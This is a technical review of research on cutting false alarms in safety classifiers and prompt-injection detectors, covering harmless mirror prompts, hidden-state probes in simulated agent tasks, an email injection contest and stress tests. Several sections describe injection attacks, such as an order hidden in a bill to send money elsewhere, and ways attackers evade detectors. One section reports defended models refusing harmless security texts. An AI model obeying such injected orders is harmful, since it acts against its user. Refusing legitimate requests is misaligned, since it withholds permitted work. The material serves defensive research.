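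Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 87% below the earlier rate of 0.38%. The design also changed, so this drop isn't evidence for better hard negatives either. A classifier that takes little compute now screens every exchange using Claude's internal activations. If it flags one, a more powerful stage evaluates the prompt and reply together. Only this second stage can block the exchange, so the first can raise many false alarms without users noticing. For instance, if the first stage flagged 2% of harmless exchanges and the second confirmed one in forty of those flags, the final rate would be 0.05%. Anthropic's ideas for future work include training on examples targeted at the boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

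### A harmless mirror for every harmful topic

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of open guards whose training centres on such targeted examples. The company Astroware AI built them and released two models, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, in July 2026. Like Anthropic's classifiers, they flag harmful requests in general.

The constitution has 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, it records the words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that are easiest to confuse with it. The entry on arson lists "accelerant" and "pour pattern" among the shared words, and fire investigation and fire science among the legitimate uses. Astroware turned the entries into training data in several steps:

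1. Take a real prompt as a model of style, so that the generated text doesn't sound too clean.
2. Have a language model write a harmful prompt and its harmless mirror in one go. The two share their topic, tone and suspicious vocabulary, but the mirror has a legitimate purpose from a fixed list of nine, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic.
3. Apply the same disguises to both sides, including role play, encodings and unusual formats, so that the disguise itself is no clue to the label.
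4. Translate the prompts and their mirrors into 46 languages.
5. Run automatic checks, in which another model rewrites prompts that have drifted from their description.
6. Keep each pair, with all its variants and translations, in the same part of the data, so that the guard never trains on one half and faces the other in a test.

The whole build stops if any mirror is missing. The mirrors adapt the counterfactual data of Kaushik and colleagues, but the generator writes a new, realistic request instead of making minimal edits. Like looser counterfactuals, the mirrors can therefore introduce new shortcuts. The plan for each mirror names four to six real laws, cases or organisations and ends with an instruction not to give operational detail. If much of this wording reaches the training prompts, the guard could learn to treat requests that cite laws and disclaim bad intentions as harmless.

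The finished collection contains about 1.26 million prompts in three groups:

| Group | Share | Example of a topic | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35.0% | Choosing an accelerant for arson | What to flag |
| Harmless, near a forbidden topic | 47.9% | Analysing a fire investigation report | To allow legitimate requests with alarming words |
| Ordinary harmless | 17.2% | Cooking, programming, schoolwork | To allow everyday requests |

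Astroware separates the two harmless groups because they address different false alarms. A guard can wrongly flag a question about forensic chemistry because it is close to a harmful one, or an everyday request because of its odd format or aggressive tone. The everyday group also includes harmless role play and claims of authority, much like WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

In an early version, only the harmful prompts were translated, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless mirrors as well reduced the problem, but the released 0.8B model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones on a multilingual test.

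Astroware blames thin coverage, stating that these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful training prompts. But its own breakdown shows a smaller share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean together (25.4%) than for the Indic languages (28.7%), and the guard flagged only 22.5% of harmless prompts in those three languages.

Across seven public English benchmarks, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 score of 90.9% for the 0.8B model, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the other open guards, has 7 billion parameters and averaged an F1 score of 87.0%. Astroware ran these tests itself, and some of the figures conflict. The false-positive rate for English is 22.1% in the multilingual results but 4.3% in the accompanying text. For the 4B model, it is 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another.

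The training data also included prompts from the training portions of several of these benchmarks. About 49,550 came from WildGuard, where the 0.8B model leads the best other guard by 7 points. Astroware kept the test portions out, but the model was still trained on many prompts of the same kind. On HarmBench, which isn't among the listed sources, it scored slightly below the best other guard.

None of the reported experiments isolates the effect of the mirrors. One could replace them with the same number of harmless prompts on random topics, retrain the same network, and compare false alarms at equal recall. Without such a test, the low false-positive rate could come from the mirrors, the everyday prompts, the public data or the size of the collection. The best evidence that paired data reduces false alarms is indirect and comes from the film reviews, the hate speech project of Vidgen and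 colleagues, and DARWIN-Guard's disguised harmless prompts.

### What word lists and policies leave out

MOF's 1,000 sentences take little effort to make, and they target the errors of one particular detector. But they help only if a flagged token causes the false alarm. The password confirmation that ProtectAI v2 flagged might contain no such token, and the cause could instead be a combination of words, the format of a tool's output or the absence of ordinary prose. A word list also contains no information about purpose, so MOF can't teach a guard to tell a fire investigator from an arsonist when both write about accelerants.

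A policy can cover that difference, along with topics for which no attack data exists yet. But it only covers what its writers thought of, and HaloGuard's constitution was finished before any classifier had made a mistake. Like the rule for choosing image regions that Shrivastava and colleagues tested, it can miss the examples a model gets wrong. No list of easily confused topics would have included the Chinese sentence about the weather. A policy on harmful content may also leave out injections. An email that asks a colleague to ignore an earlier message isn't related to any harmful topic, so the mirrors would not include it.

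A developer could combine the two approaches by generating harmless prompts from a policy, running the current detector on them, and writing more of the kinds it flags.

### Are the apparent errors really errors?

When a boundary has hard examples on both sides, measured error rates depend on who decides where it lies. Astroware reviewed 1,420 apparent errors its guards made on the English benchmarks. Unnamed reviewers checked each one against HaloGuard's own constitution. They attributed 648 (45.6%) to the guard and 731 (51.5%) to the benchmark's label, and left 41 undecided.

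The reviewers considered 77% of the harmful prompts that the guard had apparently missed to be harmless. Examples include "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for a plan for world domination. They considered only 3% of the apparent false alarms to be harmful prompts that the benchmark had mislabeled. Correcting the labels lowered the 0.8B model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 score to 95.3%. The false-positive rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, mostly because the corrected labels increased the total number of harmless prompts.

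Many of the labels are plausibly wrong, and few people would call a joke about men harmful. But the reviewers settled each dispute using the constitution that had also shaped the guard's training data, which gave the guard an advantage over the benchmark. They also reviewed only the guard's apparent errors, so the review could raise its score but never lower it. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 harmless jokes as harmful, and the guard flags 40 of them. The 60 it lets through count as misses until the reviewers clear them. The 40 it flags count as successes, so nobody reviews them, although they are false alarms under the constitution. Astroware calls its corrected figures conservative because the reviewers didn't get to every error, but this bias works in the opposite direction. Reviewing a random sample of the answers counted as correct would show how large the bias is.

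The result also matters for mining, even if the exact figures are off. If 77% of the apparent misses are actually harmless, a developer who retrains on all of them as hard positives will mostly teach the guard to flag harmless requests. The apparent false alarms would be much safer to train on, since nearly all of them were indeed false alarms.

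## Can matched pairs keep a detector from learning the setting of an attack?

The harmless mirrors in HaloGuard's training data share an attack's topic and vocabulary. An attack on an AI agent also has a setting. It reaches the agent at a particular point in a task, inside a particular kind of document and often in a recognisable format. A detector that learns this setting will flag harmless text that appears in it.

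### How a probe screens what an agent reads

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that open a file or make a payment. If a user asks a banking agent to pay the December bill, it works in a loop:

1. The model reads the request and writes a command to open the bill.
2. The software around the model runs the command and adds the tool's output, here the text of the bill, to the conversation.
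3. The model reads the longer conversation and writes its next command, here a payment.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model writes a final reply to the user.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, point out that language models have no formal way to separate instructions from data. Anyone who can add text to the bill can therefore add an order to send money elsewhere, and the model may obey it in step 3. Their test environment simulates four applications: banking, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. It includes 97 user tasks and marks the places in the data where researchers can insert an injection.

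A linear probe can screen every tool output with less compute than a separate detector because it reuses numbers that the agent's own model computes anyway. Each layer of the model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. The probe computes a raw score, $w\cdot h + b$, from the hidden state $h$ at the last token before the model's reply, and the logistic function turns this raw score into the final score. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the final score passes the threshold, the tool output goes to a slower second check, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, so each false alarm adds one more check.

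In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on eight models in AgentDojo. They labeled each moment when the agent was about to act as positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for each model scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on applications, attacks and system prompts that were absent from training.

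### Passing the test with seven numbers

The negatives in that test come from the same attacked runs as the positives, but from earlier or later moments. If the injection is always in the bill and the agent always opens the bill first, then all the positives and none of the negatives come right after the first tool output. A program could then score 1.0 by counting tool outputs.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured how well a classifier can do by such counting alone. They ran six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, about 23,000 times each in AgentDojo, then trained a classifier on only seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt,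 the latest tool output, and all tool outputs together.

This classifier scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard test in applications it had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Probes trained in the standard way scored 0.97 to 1.00. The position numbers alone were enough to score 0.80 to 0.86. The lengths accounted for the rest of the classifier's score, because an injection usually makes a tool output longer.

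Testing on new applications doesn't reveal the shortcut, because AgentDojo places injections at similar moments in all of them. Dong and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing AUROC on training data with AUROC on unfamiliar data. This comparison can't detect a shortcut that works equally well on both, so the narrower gap they found with larger training sets, which they took as a good sign, doesn't rule one out.

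Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had already raised the problem with a single web agent. Their probe separated screenshots with an attack banner from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. It scored only 0.489, no better than guessing, when the clean screenshots were replaced by ones showing the same banner filled with scrambled letters. The test had only 20 such pairs, and the probe did somewhat better against banners with harmless commands (0.718), so it may have picked up some of the content. For injections in text, four numbers reached a perfect 1.000, but one of them was the growth in prompt length compared with the clean version of the same step, which a monitor in use could never measure. The seven numbers in the later study include nothing of this kind.

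### Clean twins, look-alikes and plain requests

Kale and Vishwanath built their test cases around one attack format, a marked block of text addressed to the agent and signed in the user's name. For each moment at which an agent had just read such a block, they prepared four alternatives. In the banking example they look like this:

| Test case | What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? |
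|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The bill, with a block ordering a transfer to another account | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The bill, with the same order but no block around it | Yes |
| Clean twin | The ordinary bill, at the same moment of the same task | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The bill, with the same block announcing that a meeting has moved | No |
| Harmless instruction | The bill, with a sentence asking a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

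The label depends on whether the text contains an instruction for the agent to do something its user did not request. The real attack and its twin form a matched pair, similar to the examples in a contrast set. In a check on four of the models, inserting the injection back into the clean run reproduced the attacked prompt exactly in 85% to 89% of cases. In the rest, the two runs had already diverged.

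Against clean twins, the seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, while the standard probes had a median of 0.87 in familiar applications. The probes had therefore learned something about the injection itself. But at a threshold of 0.5, they flagged a median of 80% of the twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions.

The proposed remedy is to add the same kinds of cases to the training data. For each formatted attack, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean twin and a look-alike as negatives and the plain-text attack as a positive. They also added every other moment from the clean runs. The look-alikes in training and testing used different sentences, and no probe was trained on harmless instructions.

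An attack and its twin share the step number and nearly all of the conversation, so the gradients on those features largely cancel, as they did for "horror" in the matched film reviews. The look-alike does the same for the format. Kale and Vishwanath tested each addition separately, using the same classifier throughout. The first three columns of figures are medians for familiar applications and the last is for new ones, all at a threshold of 0.5:

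| Added to the standard data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged (new applications) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% | 83% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 76% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 60% |
| Plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% | 89% |
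| Twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| All additions | 17% | 11% | 33% | 58% |

Clean twins make the probe rely less on position. The same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less, so the benefit comes from matching the timing and not just from extra harmless data. Look-alikes make the probe rely less on format, but it still flags many twins. The plain-text attacks were meant to stop the probe from treating the format as necessary for an attack, but they changed little.

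*BrowseSafe++* (2026) trains a detector on attacked web pages paired with copies of the same pages without the injection. If the attacked and harmless pages came from separate collections, they could differ in topic, layout or source, and the detector might learn those differences instead of the injection.

### What matched negatives changed

Kale and Vishwanath's final probe differs from the standard one in both its data and its classifier, which is a logistic regression with a stronger penalty on large weights. The table separates the effects of the two changes. Its first four rows use a threshold of 0.5. The last row uses a threshold chosen to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. That row gives the share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) that each probe flagged. All figures are medians over the six models.

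| | Familiar: standard probe | Familiar: new classifier, old data | Familiar: matched negatives | New: standard probe | New: new classifier, old data | New: matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 89% | 58% |
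| Successful attacks flagged | 79% | 91% | 95% | 80% | 69% | 82% |

In familiar applications, most of the drop in false alarms comes from the new data. The new classifier contributes 12 of the 16 points by which the final probe beats the standard one at detecting successful attacks. Median AUROC against clean twins rose from 0.87 to 0.92 with the new classifier, then to 0.98 after adding the new data, although all three versions scored nearly perfectly on the standard test.

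Kale and Vishwanath estimate how much time this would save in use, assuming that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack and that a second check takes one second. At a threshold of 0.5, the standard probe would send a median 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, which would take about 88 hours. The new probe would send 74,000, which would take about 21 hours. Both would catch nearly every successful attack. At the stricter threshold in the table's last row, both probes would send about 20,000, so the new probe would save little time but would catch more attacks.

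The look-alikes reduced false alarms more in their own format than in others. Training included attacks in six formats but look-alikes in only one, so the probe could still learn that the other five indicated an attack. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two of those five formats, the probe trained with look-alikes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications and 21% in new ones, compared with 92% and 69% for the probe trained without look-alikes. DARWIN-Guard avoids this imbalance by applying its disguises to both classes.

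### New applications and the choice of threshold

In new applications, the new probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. But the standard probe also flagged 70% of the clean twins, which contain no injection. The new probe ranked plain-text attacks above their twins more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the standard probe.

These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every raw score dropped by 2, a text with a probability of 0.73 would fall to 0.27 and no longer be flagged at a threshold of 0.5, but the AUROC would stay the same. The fall from 95% to 58% therefore reflects generally lower scores, not a poorer ranking. The look-alikes seem to cause most of the fall. Adding them alone cut the share of plain-text attacks flagged from 87% to 60% and the share of harmless instructions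 flagged from 58% to 20%, so they apparently lower the score of anything that reads like a request.

A lower threshold would recover some of the missed attacks. But with an AUROC of 0.85, the detector still scores a random clean text above a random attack about one time in seven, so catching nearly all plain-text attacks would mean flagging many clean texts too.

A developer who moves a probe to a new application can reset the threshold using the application's normal traffic, without any examples of attacks. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. The new probe then caught 74% of successful attacks and the standard probe 87%, with about the same number of second checks. With the threshold from the training applications, the new probe had a small lead. Even with the standard probe, most clean twins score below the 1% threshold and most successful attacks score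 above it, so much of the shortcut does no harm.

Resetting the threshold in this way doesn't help with the missed plain-text attacks. The new probe caught 88% of successful attacks at a threshold of 0.5. The 1% threshold is stricter, so the probe would probably miss even more of the plain-text attacks.

The comparison also depends on how many normal outputs contain harmless instructions. If a quarter did, the standard probe would need a projected 54,000 checks per million at the reset threshold, and the new probe would need 33,000. AgentDojo's traffic has few such instructions, so a test on it favours a probe that confuses them with attacks.

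Results in new applications vary widely between models. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean twins, the new probe caught 82% of attacks on Gemma-4-31B, compared with 30% for the standard probe. On Qwen3.5-9B it caught only 31%, compared with 23%, and on both Nemotron models it caught slightly fewer than the standard probe. The missed attacks often didn't work. Qwen3.5-9B obeyed 8% of the attacks its probe missed and 49% of those the probe caught. But gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B obeyed the missed attacks about as often as the caught ones.

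A much simpler detector casts some doubt on the need for hidden states. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on weighted counts of the words and word pairs in the latest tool output. Matched negatives cut the share of look-alikes it flagged in familiar applications from 81% to 4%. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks when the threshold was reset on normal traffic, more than the new probe, but only 38% with the threshold from the training applications. The attack format has the same wording in every application, which probably makes word counts unusually effective in AgentDojo. The classifier did worse on plain-text attacks.

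All of this evidence comes from simulated applications with a single system prompt. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account per application, so a probe may recognise the account number or address in applications it was trained on, though not in new ones. No one tested attacks designed to evade the probes. Dong and colleagues tested attacks that a language model had rewritten until they fooled the agent, and their probes still scored above 0.99. But they selected the rewrites only for fooling the agent, and an attacker who knew about the probe would try to fool both.

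### Hard negatives for an email assistant

Email is a difficult case because ordinary messages are full of requests. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which participants wrote emails to try to make a simulated email assistant send a specified message to a specified address. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defenses and trigger the right command.

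The participants knew which defenses they faced and learned after each attempt how far it had got. In all, 839 people made 461,640 attempts using 208,095 different prompts, and fewer than 1% succeeded completely. In a second phase, the organisers strengthened the defenses and blocked near-copies of earlier attacks.

Afterwards, the organisers reran the detectors on attacks that had triggered the command. Two versions of a commercial text classifier caught 60% and 68% of those from the first phase, but only 43% and 49% of those from the second. Abdelnabi and colleagues say this is because many of the attacks resembled normal work email. TaskTracker, a linear probe, caught more: 76% to 95% in the first phase and 90% to 99.8% in the second, depending on the underlying model. It classifies the change in a model's hidden state from before the model reads the emails to after, so each conversation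 serves as its own comparison.

Hashmi, Patel and Yin used the contest data to train a detector in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*. They added data from a second collection, BIPIA. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, built it by inserting malicious instructions at the beginning, middle or end of emails, news articles, tables and code. For hard negatives, Hashmi and colleagues used NotInject's harmless sentences with trigger words, taking turns to train on some and test on others. Their basic detector counts words and word pairs:

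| Training data | NotInject sentences flagged | F1 on BIPIA | AUROC on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject and BIPIA | 65.2% | 0.770 | 0.899 |
| The same, with NotInject | 0.6% | 0.730 | 0.904 |

The F1 score fell by 4 points even though the ranking was as good as before. As with the probes, the hard negatives seem to have shifted the scores relative to the threshold without making attacks harder to distinguish. Raising the threshold instead of retraining worked much worse. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of NotInject, one detector caught only 36.9% of BIPIA's attacks.

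These hard negatives are not matched to the attacks, which sit inside emails and other documents, so the detector could have learned to recognise NotInject's style. A fairer test would use emails that come from the same mailbox as the attacks and contain requests to a human reader.

The full system adds to the word counter four classifiers that predict how far an attack will get, for example whether it will trigger a command, and a component that checks whether an email asks for an action the user didn't request. A logistic regression combines their scores. On one split of the data, with a strict threshold, the system averaged an F1 score of 0.451 over five collections and flagged none of 113 NotInject sentences. Without NotInject in training, the average fell to 0.038 and the system flagged six of the sentences. The researchers set the strict threshold on other NotInject sentences, so a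 detector that gives such sentences high scores needs a threshold that few attacks score above.

The strict system also failed on unfamiliar attacks, catching 2.3% of 1,272 injections that NVIDIA had generated for agents in nine fields. At a more lenient threshold, a version of the system caught all of them but flagged 28% of NotInject. GPT-4.1-mini, a general OpenAI language model not trained for the task, caught 75% of the injections and flagged about 1.5% of NotInject.

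Hashmi and colleagues also tested the detector against attackers who knew its weights. Padding an attack with random harmless emails didn't lower recall, but repeating the words that the detector associated most strongly with harmless text did.

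## Do fewer false alarms on constructed prompts mean fewer on real ones?

After training on some of NotInject's sentences, Hashmi and colleagues' email detector almost stopped flagging the rest, but it may only have learned their style. Testing whether hard negatives reduce false alarms more widely requires harmless prompts from a different source, which Shire and Kim included in PIDS-Bench.

### Harmless prompts from two kinds of source

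Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts, about half of them injections. Two were neural networks, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and the third counted words and word pairs. They tested the detectors on prompts similar to the training prompts and on a stress set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts or the behaviour of language models.

They wrote 600 of the stress prompts themselves, 75 in each of eight families, such as security education, guardrail design and harmless role play. Their guidelines required wording that resembles an injection and ruled out any attempt to manipulate a model. The other 872 came from public collections: 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M (people's conversations with chatbots), 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly-15K. A filter picked the public prompts by topic, without using any detector's output.

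To keep test material out of training, Shire and Kim put all paraphrases of a text in the same part of the data and confirmed that no stress prompt appears in the training set. None of the harmless training prompts came from LMSYS, and the only ones from OpenAssistant and Dolly were paraphrases of other texts.

They also checked the labels on a sample of 200 stress prompts. One of the researchers judged 197 harmless and 3 not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who saw neither those judgements nor any detector's output, agreed on 199 of the 200. The paper gives an error rate of 0.5%, but this is really the rate of disagreement. The reported agreement statistic (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85) fits only if both annotators doubted the same three prompts and the second doubted one more, so between 1.5% and 2% of the labels are questionable. That is still far too few to explain the false-positive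 rates below, which are averages over five training runs at a threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Public stress prompts | Authored stress prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word counts | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

DeBERTa's F1 score of 98.8% on the ordinary test did not predict that it would flag nearly a third of the public stress prompts.

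Four detectors that other developers had released show how much the choice of source can matter. The recall figures come from the ordinary test:

| Detector | Public stress prompts flagged | Authored stress prompts flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 85.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 23.7% | 9.7% | 42.0% |
| Deepset | 82.5% | 77.3% | 94.4% |

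ProtectAI v2 raised the fewest false alarms on the public prompts, and Llama Guard 3 raised the fewest on the authored ones. ProtectAI v2 flagged harmless text four times as often as Llama Guard 3 on the authored prompts, but about a third as often on the public ones. A developer who compared the two only on authored prompts would wrongly expect Llama Guard 3 to raise fewer false alarms on the public prompts too.

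### What 419 hard negatives changed

Shire and Kim then wrote 419 more harmless prompts with security-related wording, removed any that overlapped with the test sets, and added them to the training data. They call these prompts hard negatives, although they describe no step that kept only the ones a detector flagged. They retrained both neural networks five times with the new prompts and changed nothing else:

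| Measure | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Authored stress prompts flagged | 48.1% → 0.1% | 48.4% → 1.2% |
| Public stress prompts flagged | 31.4% → 31.0% | 46.1% → 39.0% |
| Whole stress set flagged | 38.3% → 18.4% | 47.0% → 23.6% |
| F1, ordinary test | 98.8% → 98.9% | 98.3% → 98.3% |
| F1, specialised fields | 96.0% → 94.7% | 88.9% → 86.2% |

DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the whole stress set halved, but almost all of the improvement was on authored prompts. False alarms fell from about 563 to 271, and of the 292 that disappeared, about 288 were on authored prompts and 4 on public ones.

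DeBERTa's change on the public prompts is well within the variation between training runs (p = 0.90). DistilBERT's 7-point fall could be real, but with only five pairs of runs it isn't statistically significant either (p = 0.13). The retrained DistilBERT still flags well over a third of the public prompts.

Adding more hard negatives of the same kind seems unlikely to help. When Shire and Kim trained on 100, 200, 300 or all 419 of them, the false-alarm rate on public prompts varied slightly, with no trend, so 100 were apparently enough to get whatever benefit there was.

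The retrained detectors did worse than the originals in the last row of the table, which covers 2,000 prompts in medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks. The paper doesn't report whether they missed more attacks or raised more false alarms. More missed attacks would fit what Kale and Vishwanath found in new applications, where hard negatives lowered the scores of attacks as well. But the original detectors had both problems. The original DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of the attacks on programming assistants and flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts.

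The most likely explanation for the main result is that the authored stress prompts resemble the 419 training prompts in phrasing as well as topic. The same researchers wrote both sets, so a detector that had learned their phrasing from the training prompts would classify the stress prompts as harmless. Training a classifier to tell authored harmless prompts from public ones would show how recognisable that phrasing is.

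### Why a different threshold doesn't help

A developer might try raising the threshold instead of retraining. In one DeBERTa training run before the hard negatives were added, 62.8% of the stress prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore clear at most about 5% of them. A still higher threshold clears more but also starts to miss attacks.

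Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range, looking for one that flagged at most 10% of the public prompts and kept the F1 score on the ordinary test at 95% or above. None of the three detectors had such a threshold in any run. The lowest false-positive rate that kept the F1 score high enough averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word counter. (One figure in the paper doesn't fit. It gives DeBERTa a recall of 92.2% at a threshold that flags 10% of the whole stress set. If nearly all of its other flags were correct, the F1 score there would be about 96%.)

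Poor calibration doesn't explain the false alarms either. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the prompts it scores 0.8 are attacks. Both networks were overconfident, and Shire and Kim corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number. For DeBERTa the best number was about 2, so a raw score of 4, which the logistic function turns into 0.98, became 2, which it turns into 0.88. The average gap between DeBERTa's scores and the true frequencies fell by more than half, but its false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 stayed at 38.3%. That threshold corresponds to a raw score of 0, and dividing a raw score by a positive number can't change its sign, so no prompt crossed the threshold.

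Other ways of rescaling can move prompts across the threshold, but if they keep the prompts in the same order, they have the same effect on classifications as changing the threshold. If a harmless prompt moves below the threshold, every attack that scores lower than it will also be below the threshold.

A threshold chosen on one kind of harmless text may also be wrong for another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three released detectors so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public collection. At those thresholds, ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of NotInject, and the larger and smaller versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%. ProtectAI v2 also flagged 40% of a set of harmless emails and tables.

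### Instruction-like wording or an unfamiliar source?

The public prompts may have stayed hard because many are phrased as instructions. To test this, Shire and Kim marked every public prompt that assigns the model a role, tells it to imagine a situation, or orders it to run something. Before the hard negatives were added to its training data, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the rest. Differences between the collections don't account for the gap, because it also appears within a single collection. Among LMSYS prompts that don't discuss AI, DeBERTa flagged 62.7% of the marked prompts and 38.3% of the rest.

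A prompt's source has its own effect on whether DeBERTa flags it. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. Shire and Kim separated the effects of source and instruction-like form with partial correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together when a third is held fixed. Being flagged had a correlation of 0.25 with instruction-like form when the source was held fixed, and 0.17 with the source when the form was held fixed. Both correlations are modest but too large to be chance.

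The rates for marked and unmarked prompts also imply that about a fifth of the public prompts were marked, and that these produced a little over a third of the false alarms. Most false alarms came from unmarked prompts. Some of these prompts may still read like instructions, since Shire and Kim deliberately kept their list of phrases narrow.

Vocabulary is another likely cause. In the word-count detector, whose weights are directly readable, "disregard", "guidelines" and "instructions" all count strongly towards an attack. Words of this kind appear in 22.7% of the public prompts. The detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. The neural networks may have learned similar associations, but Shire and Kim didn't check.

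Editing may also have contributed. GPT-4o-mini reworded every harmless prompt in the training data, whereas the LMSYS stress prompts are in users' own words. A detector could have learned to treat tidy wording as a sign of harmless text, which would help explain why detectors did worst on LMSYS prompts. Retraining with unedited harmless prompts would test this.

False alarms became much more common when Shire and Kim changed how 333 of the harmless stress prompts were presented. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them when they were wrapped in JSON, a format that software tools often use for their output, 79.6% when other text surrounded them, and 91.8% when they began with an imitation of a system prompt. No independent annotator checked that the altered prompts were still harmless, and the imitation system prompt is the change most likely to raise doubts about that.

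### Language models that refuse security documentation

A language model can learn similar associations when developers train it to resist injections without a separate detector. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested models trained with two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ teaches a model to follow instructions only in a marked part of its input, and SecAlign teaches it to prefer safe replies over ones that obey an injected command. The test included 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half concerned security, for instance how to bypass certificate checks on a development machine, and the rest covered subjects such as timeout settings.

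| Model | Refused, general texts | Refused, security texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

The model trained with StruQ refused everyday sentences and security texts about equally often. The SecAlign models seldom refused unless a trigger word appeared in a security text, so a test that used trigger words only in everyday sentences would have shown almost nothing wrong with them.

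These numbers can't be used as refusal rates. Li and Zhao picked the 61 texts from an earlier run because the undefended model had completed the task and a defended one had refused, so the undefended models' zero refusals result from the selection. The selection may also have exaggerated the differences between the defended models, depending on which of them produced the most refusals used to pick the texts. The paper reports that a third defense, Meta SecAlign, refused only 0.2% of harmless prompts, but that figure comes from a different set of 1,000 prompts, half of them harmless and not selected for refusals, so it doesn't show that Meta SecAlign would have done better on the 61 texts.

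### Would hard negatives from the same public sources help?

Shire and Kim wrote their own hard negatives. The most obvious next step is to take them from the public collections instead, which they did not try. Their results therefore show a limit of authored hard negatives, not necessarily of hard negatives in general. They also didn't retrain the detectors with one source left out at a time, which would measure the effect of the source more directly than correlations can.

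Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did run an experiment of that kind, with linear probes on the hidden states of language models. The data came from 18 collections of harmless and malicious prompts, and "malicious" here included openly harmful requests. When the training data included emails from the company Enron, the probe classified 99.2% of other Enron emails correctly. When Fomin left all the Enron emails out of training, accuracy on them fell to 82.6%. Since every one of these emails is harmless, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. (The two figures come from different samples of the emails.)

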